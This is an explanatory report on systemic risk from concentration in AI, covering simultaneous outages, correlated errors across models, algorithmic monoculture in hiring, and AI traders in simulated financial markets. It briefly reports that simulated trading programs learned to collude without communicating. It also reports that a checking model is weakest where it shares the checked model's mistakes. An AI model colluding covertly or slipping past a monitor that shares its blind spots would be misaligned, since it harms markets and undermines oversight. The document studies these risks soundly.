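| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 6 hours 42 minutes |

Outages can last longer partly because delayed work arrives all at once when service returns. Cloudflare's customers could not log in to their control panel during its outage, and when the network recovered, the backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the panel for most of another hour. A rush of returning traffic may also have set off the denial-of-service protection in OpenAI's outage, though OpenAI does not say what triggered it. This rush is likely to be larger when a supplier has more customers, so concentration could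 make outages longer as well as causing many services to fail at once.

CrowdStrike's customers had machines that crashed every time they started. Such a machine may never stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so somebody has to repair it directly. An organisation with thousands of these machines needs many technicians at the same time as other customers do.

### Outages that only coincide

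Simultaneous failures do not always have a common cause. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceX's Grok all went down on the same morning. Walker (2026) observed that day, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that such outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI had a routing error, which it fixed in about 34 minutes, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic had an infrastructure problem. SpaceX had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

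Two of the three outages are plausibly linked. SpaceX apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of those partners and rents a SpaceX data centre called Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, June 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A hospital that kept Grok as a backup for Claude might therefore have been relying on SpaceX for both. But as of 4 September, no public information had confirmed a common cause for the three outages.

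If three services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together for only about 32 seconds a year. This result is very sensitive to timing. If all the downtime falls in the busiest tenth of the year's hours, when demand is highest and engineers are making changes, each service is down for 10% of those hours, and all three are down together for about 53 minutes a year. Shared working hours can therefore make overlaps a hundred times as common, even if the suppliers share no components.

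*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a larger cluster of disruptions, at seven organisations in seven days in November 2026. On 11 November a failed server upgrade interrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools. Microsoft later traced the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer. On 13 November a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. Systems failed at United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency the next day.

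The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that cybercriminals had caused them. The five companies also reported no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Such a cluster can easily happen by chance. If 500 large organisations each have one newsworthy outage every three years, independently of the others, about three happen in an average week, and seven or more happen in about two weeks of every year. Journalists are probably also quicker to report an outage when several others have just happened.

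The NSA's case does show how AI could help cause a real cluster. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the agency's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Some systems did not restart properly after staff installed the patches. AI had helped find the flaws the month before. Many organisations may rush to install the same patch in the same week, and some will then fail together while every supplier's service is running normally. There is no evidence that this explains the other outages in the November cluster.

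Coincidences can also mislead the people repairing an outage. While Cloudflare's network was failing, its status page went down too, even though the page runs on computers independent of Cloudflare's. Some of its engineers took this as a sign of an attack on both. In fact, the oversized file had caused the network failure, and the status page had failed by chance.

### What limits the harm

Most of these outages were over within a day, and many uses of AI can wait that long. If an outage lasts D hours and a task can wait for T hours, the outage does harm for

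max(0, D − T)

hours. Suppose a discharge summary can wait four hours. OpenAI's outages of 14 and 25 July 2026 would then have done no harm, and its outage of 23 July would have done harm for two hours and 42 minutes. An outage as long as the one at AWS would have done harm for ten and a half hours. The same reasoning applies to the hospitals' 88 hours of downtime a year. Spread over 350 outages of 15 minutes each, it would do no harm to discharge summaries. In a single outage, it would do about 84 hours of harm. Averages hide the length of outages as well as how many customers they reach.

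Some tasks can tolerate almost no interruption. A bank that uses a model to screen card payments has to approve or refuse each one while the customer waits. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both wrong. As organisations give AI more work of this kind, a 40-minute outage could do more harm than a six-hour outage does today.

Manual work fills part of the gap. If doctors can write discharge summaries at 60% of the usual rate without the drafting tool, an outage of six hours and 42 minutes leaves them about two hours and 40 minutes of normal work to catch up on. Manual work also has an advantage over most technical backups, because doctors at one hospital can keep typing even if another hospital's supplier fails. But it is little use to an organisation that has cut the staff who used to do the job. Sometimes the only safe manual procedure is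 to stop, as when the FAA kept aircraft on the ground, which caused cancellations and delays that continued after flights resumed.

Technical fallbacks can work before anyone has found the cause of an outage. Cloudflare's engineers routed two affected products around the failing software almost an hour and a half before they fixed the main fault. A second region or supplier can likewise keep a customer's service running, provided the backup does not depend on the part that failed. AWS's customer support centre switched to another region as planned during the October outage, but a system that held account details sent it invalid responses, so customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours.

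Organisations without a plan for outages tend to improvise. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, and whether anyone had set up accounts "just for now". A doctor whose drafting tool is down could paste a patient's notes into a free chatbot on a phone to get a summary, sending confidential records to a company that has no contract with the hospital.

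## How one model's flaws reach every system built on it

Bengio warned in January 2025 that issues with one widely used model could cause failures across finance, health care and other critical sectors. A security weakness, for example, could go unnoticed for months while every product built on the model worked normally. Even after an attacker found the weakness, some customers might never learn of the attack.

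Sharing a model mainly reduces the attacker's work. Suppose it takes six months to find a weakness in a model and one week to adapt the attack to each product. Attacking ten organisations would take more than five years of work if each used a different model, but about eight months if they all used the same one. The damage depends on what each product can do. A weakness in a tool that only drafts summaries can let an attacker corrupt or leak the text it handles, while the same weakness in a tool that approves payments can let the attacker move money.

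When the model runs behind an API, its developer can replace it for every customer at once, but there may be no single line of code to correct. The developer may have to retrain the model or block more requests, and either change can alter answers that other customers rely on. With open-weight models, each operator has to replace its own copy, and some may never do so. In a short passage on reliance on a few models, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fixing problems after release disrupts operations, and that developers and regulators struggle to track all the uses of a model that has spread across many sectors.

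*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience in the United Kingdom, lists four problems that a widely used model can cause for every firm that relies on it: correlated failures, systematic biases, outages and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the paper, all the firms feel the effects at the same time. That is true of an outage, but firms may discover a bias in different years or not at all.

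### What prompts, fine-tuning and local checks change

A software company that builds on someone else's model usually adds a prompt, which is written instructions sent to the model with each request. A prompt can help the model avoid a known fault. For example, if the model garbles drug doses in tables, the company can tell it to copy each dose word for word, which may work most of the time. A prompt is much less useful against a fault the company has not discovered.

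Fine-tuning goes further because the company trains the model on examples of its own task, which changes some or all of the model's parameters. This can remove a fault that the examples cover, but it can also introduce new ones that no other customer has. A fault that appears only in rare situations missing from the examples may well survive.

Local checks catch some of a model's errors without changing the model. For example, a hospital's software could reject any dose above the legal maximum, which would stop a tenfold overdose but let through a wrong dose that looks plausible. If one hospital's checks catch 90% of the model's dosing errors and another hospital has no checks, the second suffers ten times as much harm from the same fault. Products built on the same model can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

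Some companies use a second model to check the first, and that check is weakest where the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

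### How a flaw stays hidden

Suppose a model leaves a patient's allergy out of one discharge summary in 5,000. A hospital that writes 50 summaries a day would have such an error about once every 100 days, and its staff would probably treat each one as an isolated slip, if they noticed it at all. Across 200 such hospitals using the same model, the error would happen about twice a day, or 730 times a year. Each hospital would have too few of these errors to see a pattern, whereas all 200 would report an outage the same morning.

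Concentration can also make a flaw easier to find and fix. A developer that received reports from all 200 hospitals could find the flaw within weeks and correct it once for everyone. If the hospitals used 20 different models, each with its own rare flaw, each developer would have a twentieth of the evidence. But concentration only helps if hospitals report small errors to the software company and the company passes them on to the developer.

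Bias is harder still to notice, because each decision can look reasonable. Bengio's interim edition mentions demographic, personality and geographical biases that could spread through a dominant model into many sectors. If a bank's model turns down slightly too many applicants from one region, nobody can tell from a single refusal. The bank would have to think of comparing regions, then compare large numbers of similar applicants from each. Comparing its results with other banks' results would not help if they all used the same model.

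### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the method it replaced.

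In the main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Every candidate has a true value that the firms cannot see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator. It can instead use an algorithm from the only vendor, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. Each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and candidates always accept.

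Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, two firms can each prefer an algorithm to their human evaluators, whatever the other firm does, even though both would make better hires on average if both kept the human evaluators. Such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, and it is more accurate than the humans. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree on the best candidate, the first choice on either ranking is still better, on average, than the second choice on that same ranking. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

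In a small example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings and one that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor. This factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

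| Rankings in use | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use human evaluators | 2.241 | 2.241 |
| First firm uses the algorithm, second a human evaluator | 2.277 | 2.229 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 2.236 | 2.236 |

If both firms start with human evaluators, the first gains by switching to the algorithm, and the second then gains a little by following. Both end up slightly worse off than when they started, and neither can do better by switching back alone. They are worse off because both firms now make the algorithm's mistakes. When it ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, neither firm hires that person. With two human evaluators, both firms miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time, because the second evaluator judges the candidates independently.

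The loss in this example is only about a quarter of one percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also show that losses can be much larger when a bad hire costs a firm more than it brings in. But sharing an algorithm makes no difference in Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, and in some cases with many candidates sharing is better than independence. A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the harm. If the algorithm in this example put the best candidate first 64% of the time, both firms' average would rise to 2.269, and sharing it would be worthwhile.

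The result also holds only if one firm's choice removes a candidate from the other firm's pool, as happens in hiring and perhaps in lending. Two hospitals that draft discharge summaries with the same model don't compete in this way, so each gains from a more accurate model. Where the result does apply, the damage would be hard to see, because each firm could show that the algorithm ranks candidates better than its own staff did, and neither would know about the good candidate both had passed over.

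### When every system fails the same person

For an applicant, the worst outcome is rejection everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of how often this happens compared with what chance would produce. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent:

R = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

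where f₁ is the first system's failure rate, f₂ the second's, and so on for k systems. If two firms each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, independence predicts that both will reject 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both actually reject 10%, the measure is 10/4, or 2.5. A value of 1 is what independent errors would produce.

The measure's highest possible value depends on the failure rates. Two firms that each wrongly reject 20% of applicants cannot score above 5, while two that each wrongly reject 1% can score up to 100. The score can therefore be high even when very few people are wrongly rejected by both firms. A score above 1 also doesn't prove that the systems share anything. Suppose half of all applicants have confusing CVs, each firm independently wrongly rejects 40% of those, and neither wrongly rejects anyone else. Each firm's failure rate is 20%, but 8% of applicants are rejected by both, so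 the score is 2. To measure the effect of sharing a component, researchers have to compare systems that share one with similar systems that don't.

Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison for training data, using simple models and records that included German credit files and US census surveys. Each group of models made several predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models in a group either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing a sample generally raised the measure, although in some cases it made no difference or lowered it. The models' error rates were nearly identical in both arrangements, so a regulator who tested each model for accuracy would have missed the effect. An audit by race could also miss it, because the measure was close to 1 for racial groups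 and higher for individuals.

The results for shared foundation models were less clear-cut. In the image experiments, the researchers built systems that judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some systems used CLIP, a foundation model for images, which the researchers either fine-tuned or kept fixed while training only a simple classifier on its output, a method called probing. They trained other systems from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. They expected the systems trained from scratch to have the most varied failures, but those systems scored highest on the measure of shared failures. The researchers suggest that these systems all picked up the quirks of one small collection of photographs, while CLIP's much broader training made the others less sensitive to those quirks.

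Probing scored higher than fine-tuning in the experiments on images and in those on text, which used the language model RoBERTa. This suggests that adapting a model more thoroughly can make its failures less uniform. But the share of parameters changed is a poor guide to how uniform the failures will be. One method left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and scored about the same as full fine-tuning, which changed them all. Many of today's products rely on prompts, which, like probing, leave every parameter unchanged. These products may therefore inherit more of the model's failures than fine-tuned ones do, but the experiments did not test prompts.

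### Whether different companies' models err together

If each company's models made different mistakes, a market with more developers would have fewer shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes differ in this way, using hundreds of models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

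| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard, Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparing models against random choice can overstate their similarity, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and any model that errs picks one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. When two independent models both err, they would then give the same wrong answer 44% of the time, rather than the 33% expected from random choice. Part of the excess agreement in the table may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. This distinction hardly matters to a customer, since two systems that make the same error still fail together.

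Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference, adding about two percentage points to the agreement on HELM and about seven on Hugging Face after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and other features. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair on HELM, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who picked them as independent suppliers would have gained almost no protection against shared errors.

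Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, which they sorted into five bands by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers. Their measure corrects for how often accurate models agree simply because they are both right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. Even with this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

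*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of test questions. Because some wrong answers tempt many models, the study estimated how often each pair would agree by chance from how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answers. It also measured how alike two models are by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, since texts with common patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models would therefore have removed only about half of the excess agreement. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict the excess, which was almost the same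 for the pairs that differed most and the pairs that differed least.

Correlated errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Averaging three forecasts removes two thirds of the error, measured as variance, if their errors are independent and equal in size. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, it removes only about 15%.

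The most obvious explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test in which four families of models answered questions about 300 writing systems. All four were biased in the same direction on the same features, and to nearly the same degree. The paper attributes this to the web text they were all trained on. That is plausible, but without a comparable model trained on different text, the test cannot rule out other causes, such as similar training methods.

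Kim and colleagues also estimated what correlated errors could mean for job applicants. They had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

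The same researchers then let each firm hire one person, and the results were more mixed. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. They did best with the latest model from each company, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss from more similar errors. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because applicants it ranked highly had several offers to choose from.

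Having more developers would thus expose fewer customers to a flaw unique to one model, but it would not remove the mistakes that models from different companies share. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The studies of wrong answers and forecasts give that warning some support, but they did not test for security weaknesses. An attack that works on one company's model could still fail on another's, even if both models get the same exam questions wrong.

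### What more training can and cannot repair

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Its proofs cover models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The answer depends on whether the errors come from gaps in the data or from chance in training.

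Training more models doesn't help when the data they share have a gap. Suppose a group of well-qualified applicants makes up one in 1,000 of the population, and the training data cover 1,000 people. The chance that the data include nobody from this group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they include nobody, nothing in the data shows that these applicants are qualified, and every model trained on the data may reject the whole group, however accurate it is overall. The chance of missing the group falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires multiplying the amount of data by at least a constant times log(1/γ), whatever the learning method.

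Training also involves chance, for example in the starting values of a model's parameters, and errors from this source are easier to reduce. Cohen and colleagues considered training methods that are nearly repeatable: with the same random choices but a new sample of people, the decision about any given person changes with a probability of at most ρ. Let q be the chance that one model gets that person wrong, and let it be below one half. If the developer trains k models on the same data with new random choices each time, the chance that all of them fail the person is at most

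(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data samples. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, five models all fail the person at most 0.032% of the time, and this holds for at least 90% of samples. The drawback is that highly repeatable methods need a great deal of data. Unless a developer wants repeatability for other reasons, Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on a separate part of the data.

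An appendix to the paper applies the same reasoning to systems built on a shared foundation model. Suppose that one in ten foundation models has a blind spot that makes every system built on it reject a certain applicant, and the other nine do not. If three firms build on separately trained foundation models, all three reject the applicant one time in 1,000. If they build on the same one, all three reject the applicant one time in ten, and the same would be true of thirty firms. Rerunning the fine-tuning generally cannot fix such a blind spot, because each new version starts from the same foundation model.

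## Finance: when many firms follow the same model

In the interim edition's example, banks that rely on one model all want to sell on the same day, even if nothing malfunctions, and every sale lowers the price for the others. OpenAI had raised the same possibility in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for banks that use the model to think about risks in the wider economy.

The interim edition cites *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) as its source for the mechanism. The three economists wrote their first version in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and they use "AI" to mean any algorithm that makes decisions people would otherwise make. Their examples from finance are risk-management systems and trading algorithms.

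### How better risk models make firms more alike

Daníelsson and his co-authors call a risk exogenous if investors' own actions do not change it, and endogenous if it comes from investors reacting to one another. Storm damage to insured houses is an exogenous risk, because storms do not react to insurance. A bank run is an endogenous risk, because each depositor withdraws for fear that the others will. AI is good at measuring exogenous risk because it has plenty of data and many similar events to learn from. Endogenous risk is usually worst when investors stop acting independently.

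The argument is that most financial firms want the highest expected profit within their limits on risk, so much of the difference between them comes from how they measure risk. AI systems that use the same public data and best practices would measure it in much the same way. Better measurement would also bring each firm closer to its ideal portfolio, and therefore closer to the portfolios of other firms making the same calculations. This would work well for years, and firms would come to trust the systems and take more risk. When something happened that none of the systems had encountered before, they would all revise their estimates in the same direction, and the firms would all try to sell the same assets.

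This argument applies even without a shared supplier. Daníelsson and colleagues expect a handful of dominant products, such as BlackRock's Aladdin and MSCI's RiskMetrics, to strengthen the tendency. But ten competing systems could have the same effect if each was good enough to find the same answer. Competition might even speed this up, since customers would abandon systems that gave worse answers in normal times.

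More data would not easily fix the problem, because a typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last in important ways. The size of a loss also doesn't show how dangerous it is. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by about 23%, with practically no effect on the wider economy. In 2008, losses on American subprime mortgages would have been less than $300 billion even in an extreme scenario, yet the threat of those losses crippled the financial system by exposing links that nobody had noticed.

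The paper makes a conceptual argument and presents no data of its own. Its main historical example is the summer of 2007, when the algorithms of many quantitative funds began selling the same shares and drove their prices down. Khandani and Lo, whose study the paper cites, suspected that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry and that the falling prices hurt other funds with similar holdings. The episode shows that separate firms with their own models can end up making the same trades, but it is not evidence about language models, which came more than a decade later.

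### Ten funds and one falling share

Forced selling usually involves debt. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, has borrowed another $200 million, and has invested all $300 million in one company's shares. Its lender lets it hold investments worth up to three times its own money. If the share price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $297 million and the fund's own money is down to $97 million. The fund may now hold only $291 million of investments, so it has to sell $6 million of shares, or 2% of the original $300 million.

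Now suppose ten such funds together own 40% of the company, and selling 1% of its shares lowers the price by 0.5%. Lenders enforce their limit only if the price falls by more than 1% in a day. One morning, all ten funds' models process the same news and recommend moving a tenth of each fund's holding into other investments.

The funds sell 4% of the company, and the price falls by 2%. The lenders then force each fund to sell another 4% of its original holding. That comes to 1.6% of the company and lowers the price by a further 0.8%, which forces more sales. Each round is 40% as large as the one before, and the price ends up about 3.3% lower. In general, the total fall is roughly

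d / (1 − m), where m = λ × h × (L − 1)

Here d is the fall in price caused by the first sales, λ is the percentage fall in price when investors sell 1% of the company, h is the share of the company that the funds own, and L is the most that lenders let a fund invest, as a multiple of the fund's own money. The formula overstates the fall a little, because a fund with fewer shares loses less in the next round.

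When L is 3, m is 0.4. If lenders let a fund invest five times its own money, m is 0.8 and the same news lowers the price by 10%. At six times, m reaches 1, and the selling stops only when outside buyers step in or the funds have no shares left.

The result is very different if each fund has its own model. Suppose each model recommends a sale on one trading day in ten, independently of the others. If only one fund sells, the price falls by 0.2% and no lender reacts. At least six funds would have to sell on the same day to start a round of forced sales.

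| | All ten funds share a model | Each fund has its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of funds selling per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which any fund sells | 1 in 10 | About 2 in 3 |
| Average first fall on those days | 2% | 0.3% |
| Days with forced selling | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6,800, or once in about 27 years |

The funds sell equally often in both cases. When their sales coincide, though, the price falls far enough to involve the lenders.

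Similarity between firms affects two quantities in the formula. A shared signal makes the first fall, d, larger. Similar portfolios raise h, because more of the company's owners have to sell when the price drops. Daníelsson and colleagues expect AI to increase both. The other two quantities have little to do with AI directly. Lenders and regulators decide how much funds may borrow, and λ depends on how many other investors are willing to buy.

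Only part of the 3.3% fall is damage. If the news meant that the company was worth 2% less, the funds' first sales moved the price to its correct level, and only the remaining 1.3% was an overshoot. An investor without debts could profit by buying below that level, which would limit the fall.

Such buyers need time to notice the bargain and raise the money. Danielsson and Uthemann concluded in a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make it riskier, depending on its objectives, the severity of the shock and how market participants respond to one another. But they expect future crises to be more intense, partly because AI reacts so quickly.

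### Whether AI traders follow the herd

Investors can also make the same trade by copying one another, which economists call herding. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and each investor gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. You see two investors buy, both following their hints, but your own hint is that the share is worthless. Your hint cancels one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth $100.

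If the price is fixed at $50, your best choice is to buy and ignore your hint. The same is true for everyone after you, even though the whole crowd is relying on two hints. In a real market, the first two purchases would have raised the price. If the price fully reflected them, it would now be about $84, and your best choice would be to sell because the share is worth only $70 to you. Whether to follow the herd therefore depends on how much of its information is already in the price.

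In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models as the investors. The models made more rational decisions than people had, relying mainly on private information rather than market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

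Hansen and Lee also explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, and found that this could induce them to herd when herding was the best choice. They consider this good for market discipline but still a possible concern for financial stability. The models were not perfectly rational and showed some human biases. An instruction in a prompt can affect how much a model herds, and a software company that sells an investment tool to hundreds of firms may write that instruction once for all of them.

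In slides discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* for a central bank conference, Liu stressed that theory does not settle whether AI herds less than people. AI might herd less because it is a computer program, or it might reproduce human biases. The effect on financial stability is also uncertain.

The experiment is good evidence against the worry that AI traders will copy each other's trades. It is weaker evidence against the interim edition's version of the worry, because banks that use the same model can act together without copying anyone. If nine investors each follow their own independent hint, and each hint is right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time and all nine are wrong about twice in 100,000 cases. If all nine get the same hint from the same model, they are all wrong 30% of the time. No investor copies another in either case.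 Using private information protects a market only when that information differs between investors.

### Runs and bubbles among AI agents

In other experiments, the result depended heavily on the kind of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring. Both played coordination games, where the best choice depends on what the others choose. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

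A small example shows how trial and error could produce a run. A program keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action pays. After receiving a payoff r, it updates the estimate to

Q + α(r − Q)

where α sets how quickly it learns. Suppose α is 0.5, leaving money in a bank has paid 10 so far, and withdrawing it pays 6. One day enough other depositors withdraw that staying pays nothing. The estimate for staying drops from 10 to 5, which is below 6, so the program withdraws next time. If the other programs had the same experience, they withdraw too. None of them then finds out that staying would be safe if everybody did it, unless the method makes them try it again occasionally.

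Language models do not have to learn from such losses, since they can reason from a description of the situation. Their varied behaviour makes them less likely to all withdraw at once. It also makes them harder to supervise, because supervisors can infer less about one model from a test of another. Anand and colleagues treat the choice of AI architecture as a source of financial instability in its own right.

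*Machine Spirits* looks at bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a well-known laboratory market by Hommes and colleagues, with six traders and fifty periods, and lets language models replace the people. In markets of this type, traders forecast the price of a share, and their average forecast largely determines what the price will be. If the share pays a dividend of $3 and the interest rate is 5%, its fundamental value is 3/0.05, or $60, and the price is

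(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is $60 if all six traders forecast $60, and about $79 if all six forecast $80, so an unjustified forecast nearly comes true when every trader shares it. If only one trader forecasts $80 and the other five stay at $60, the price rises only to about $63. Six copies of a model that tends to extrapolate rising prices could therefore sustain a bubble that a mixed group would dampen.

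The study found that the models it tested behaved in a wide range of ways. Earlier experiments had suggested that language models would calm markets, especially compared with people and without outside shocks. The study suggests that this result may reflect how few kinds of agent those experiments included. It also examined mixed markets and how the models adapt to one another, and argues that a new kind of AI trader would not necessarily make prices more stable.

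A difference in tasks may explain why this variety seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. The answer to a multiple-choice question does not depend on what anyone else thinks, and models that learned from similar text may share a misconception about it. Forecasting a price also involves guessing what other traders will do, and models may differ much more in how readily they follow a trend. A bank could therefore get more protection from a second model in trading than in reading company accounts, though this would need testing with the models in question.

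AI traders can also coordinate without a common supplier. In October 2026 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited research in which trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Daníelsson and colleagues cite a similar result in which pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate.

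These experiments all use small, artificial markets, without most of the lenders, regulators and outside buyers that affect a real crisis. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, warns that its results are not forecasts of real financial crises. The experiments are more useful for ruling out simple generalisations, such as that AI traders always herd or always calm a market.

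### How much AI decides at banks and funds

The agents in these experiments make their own decisions, but few financial firms yet allow AI to do so. Lagarde's speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026) gives recent European figures. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but most current uses in finance involve limited autonomy. In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

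That 5% is a share of firms, not of the money they manage, so their share of trading could be much larger or smaller. If those firms also managed 5% of the money, and only they acted on the shared signal in the ten-fund example, they would sell 0.2% of the company. The price would fall by 0.1%, far too little to start a round of forced sales.

Banks use AI mostly for tasks other than their main financial decisions. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) reports that its most common uses at EU banks include customer support, fraud detection, money laundering checks and sorting clients or transactions into groups. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* reports that Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, gave a similar list in a speech, with marketing and credit scoring added, and said that banks develop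 most of their proprietary tools in-house. These tools may still run on another company's foundation model, so banks could still depend on the same provider.

Credit scoring is the clearest exception, because it helps decide who gets a loan. If many banks' systems became more cautious in the same week, businesses could lose access to credit even though no bank had sold anything. But much of the AI in banking is not general-purpose AI. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, those that used or planned to use AI relied most on decision trees, groups of decision trees and regression, which are older statistical methods. Very few reported using language models. Generative AI has clearly spread since then, but that is weak evidence that it has replaced the older methods in credit decisions.

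Asset managers use AI, including language models, mainly to support human decisions. The few investment funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than similar funds, and in some periods investors have withdrawn money from them. Among European insurers that answered a 2024 survey, 50% used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance.

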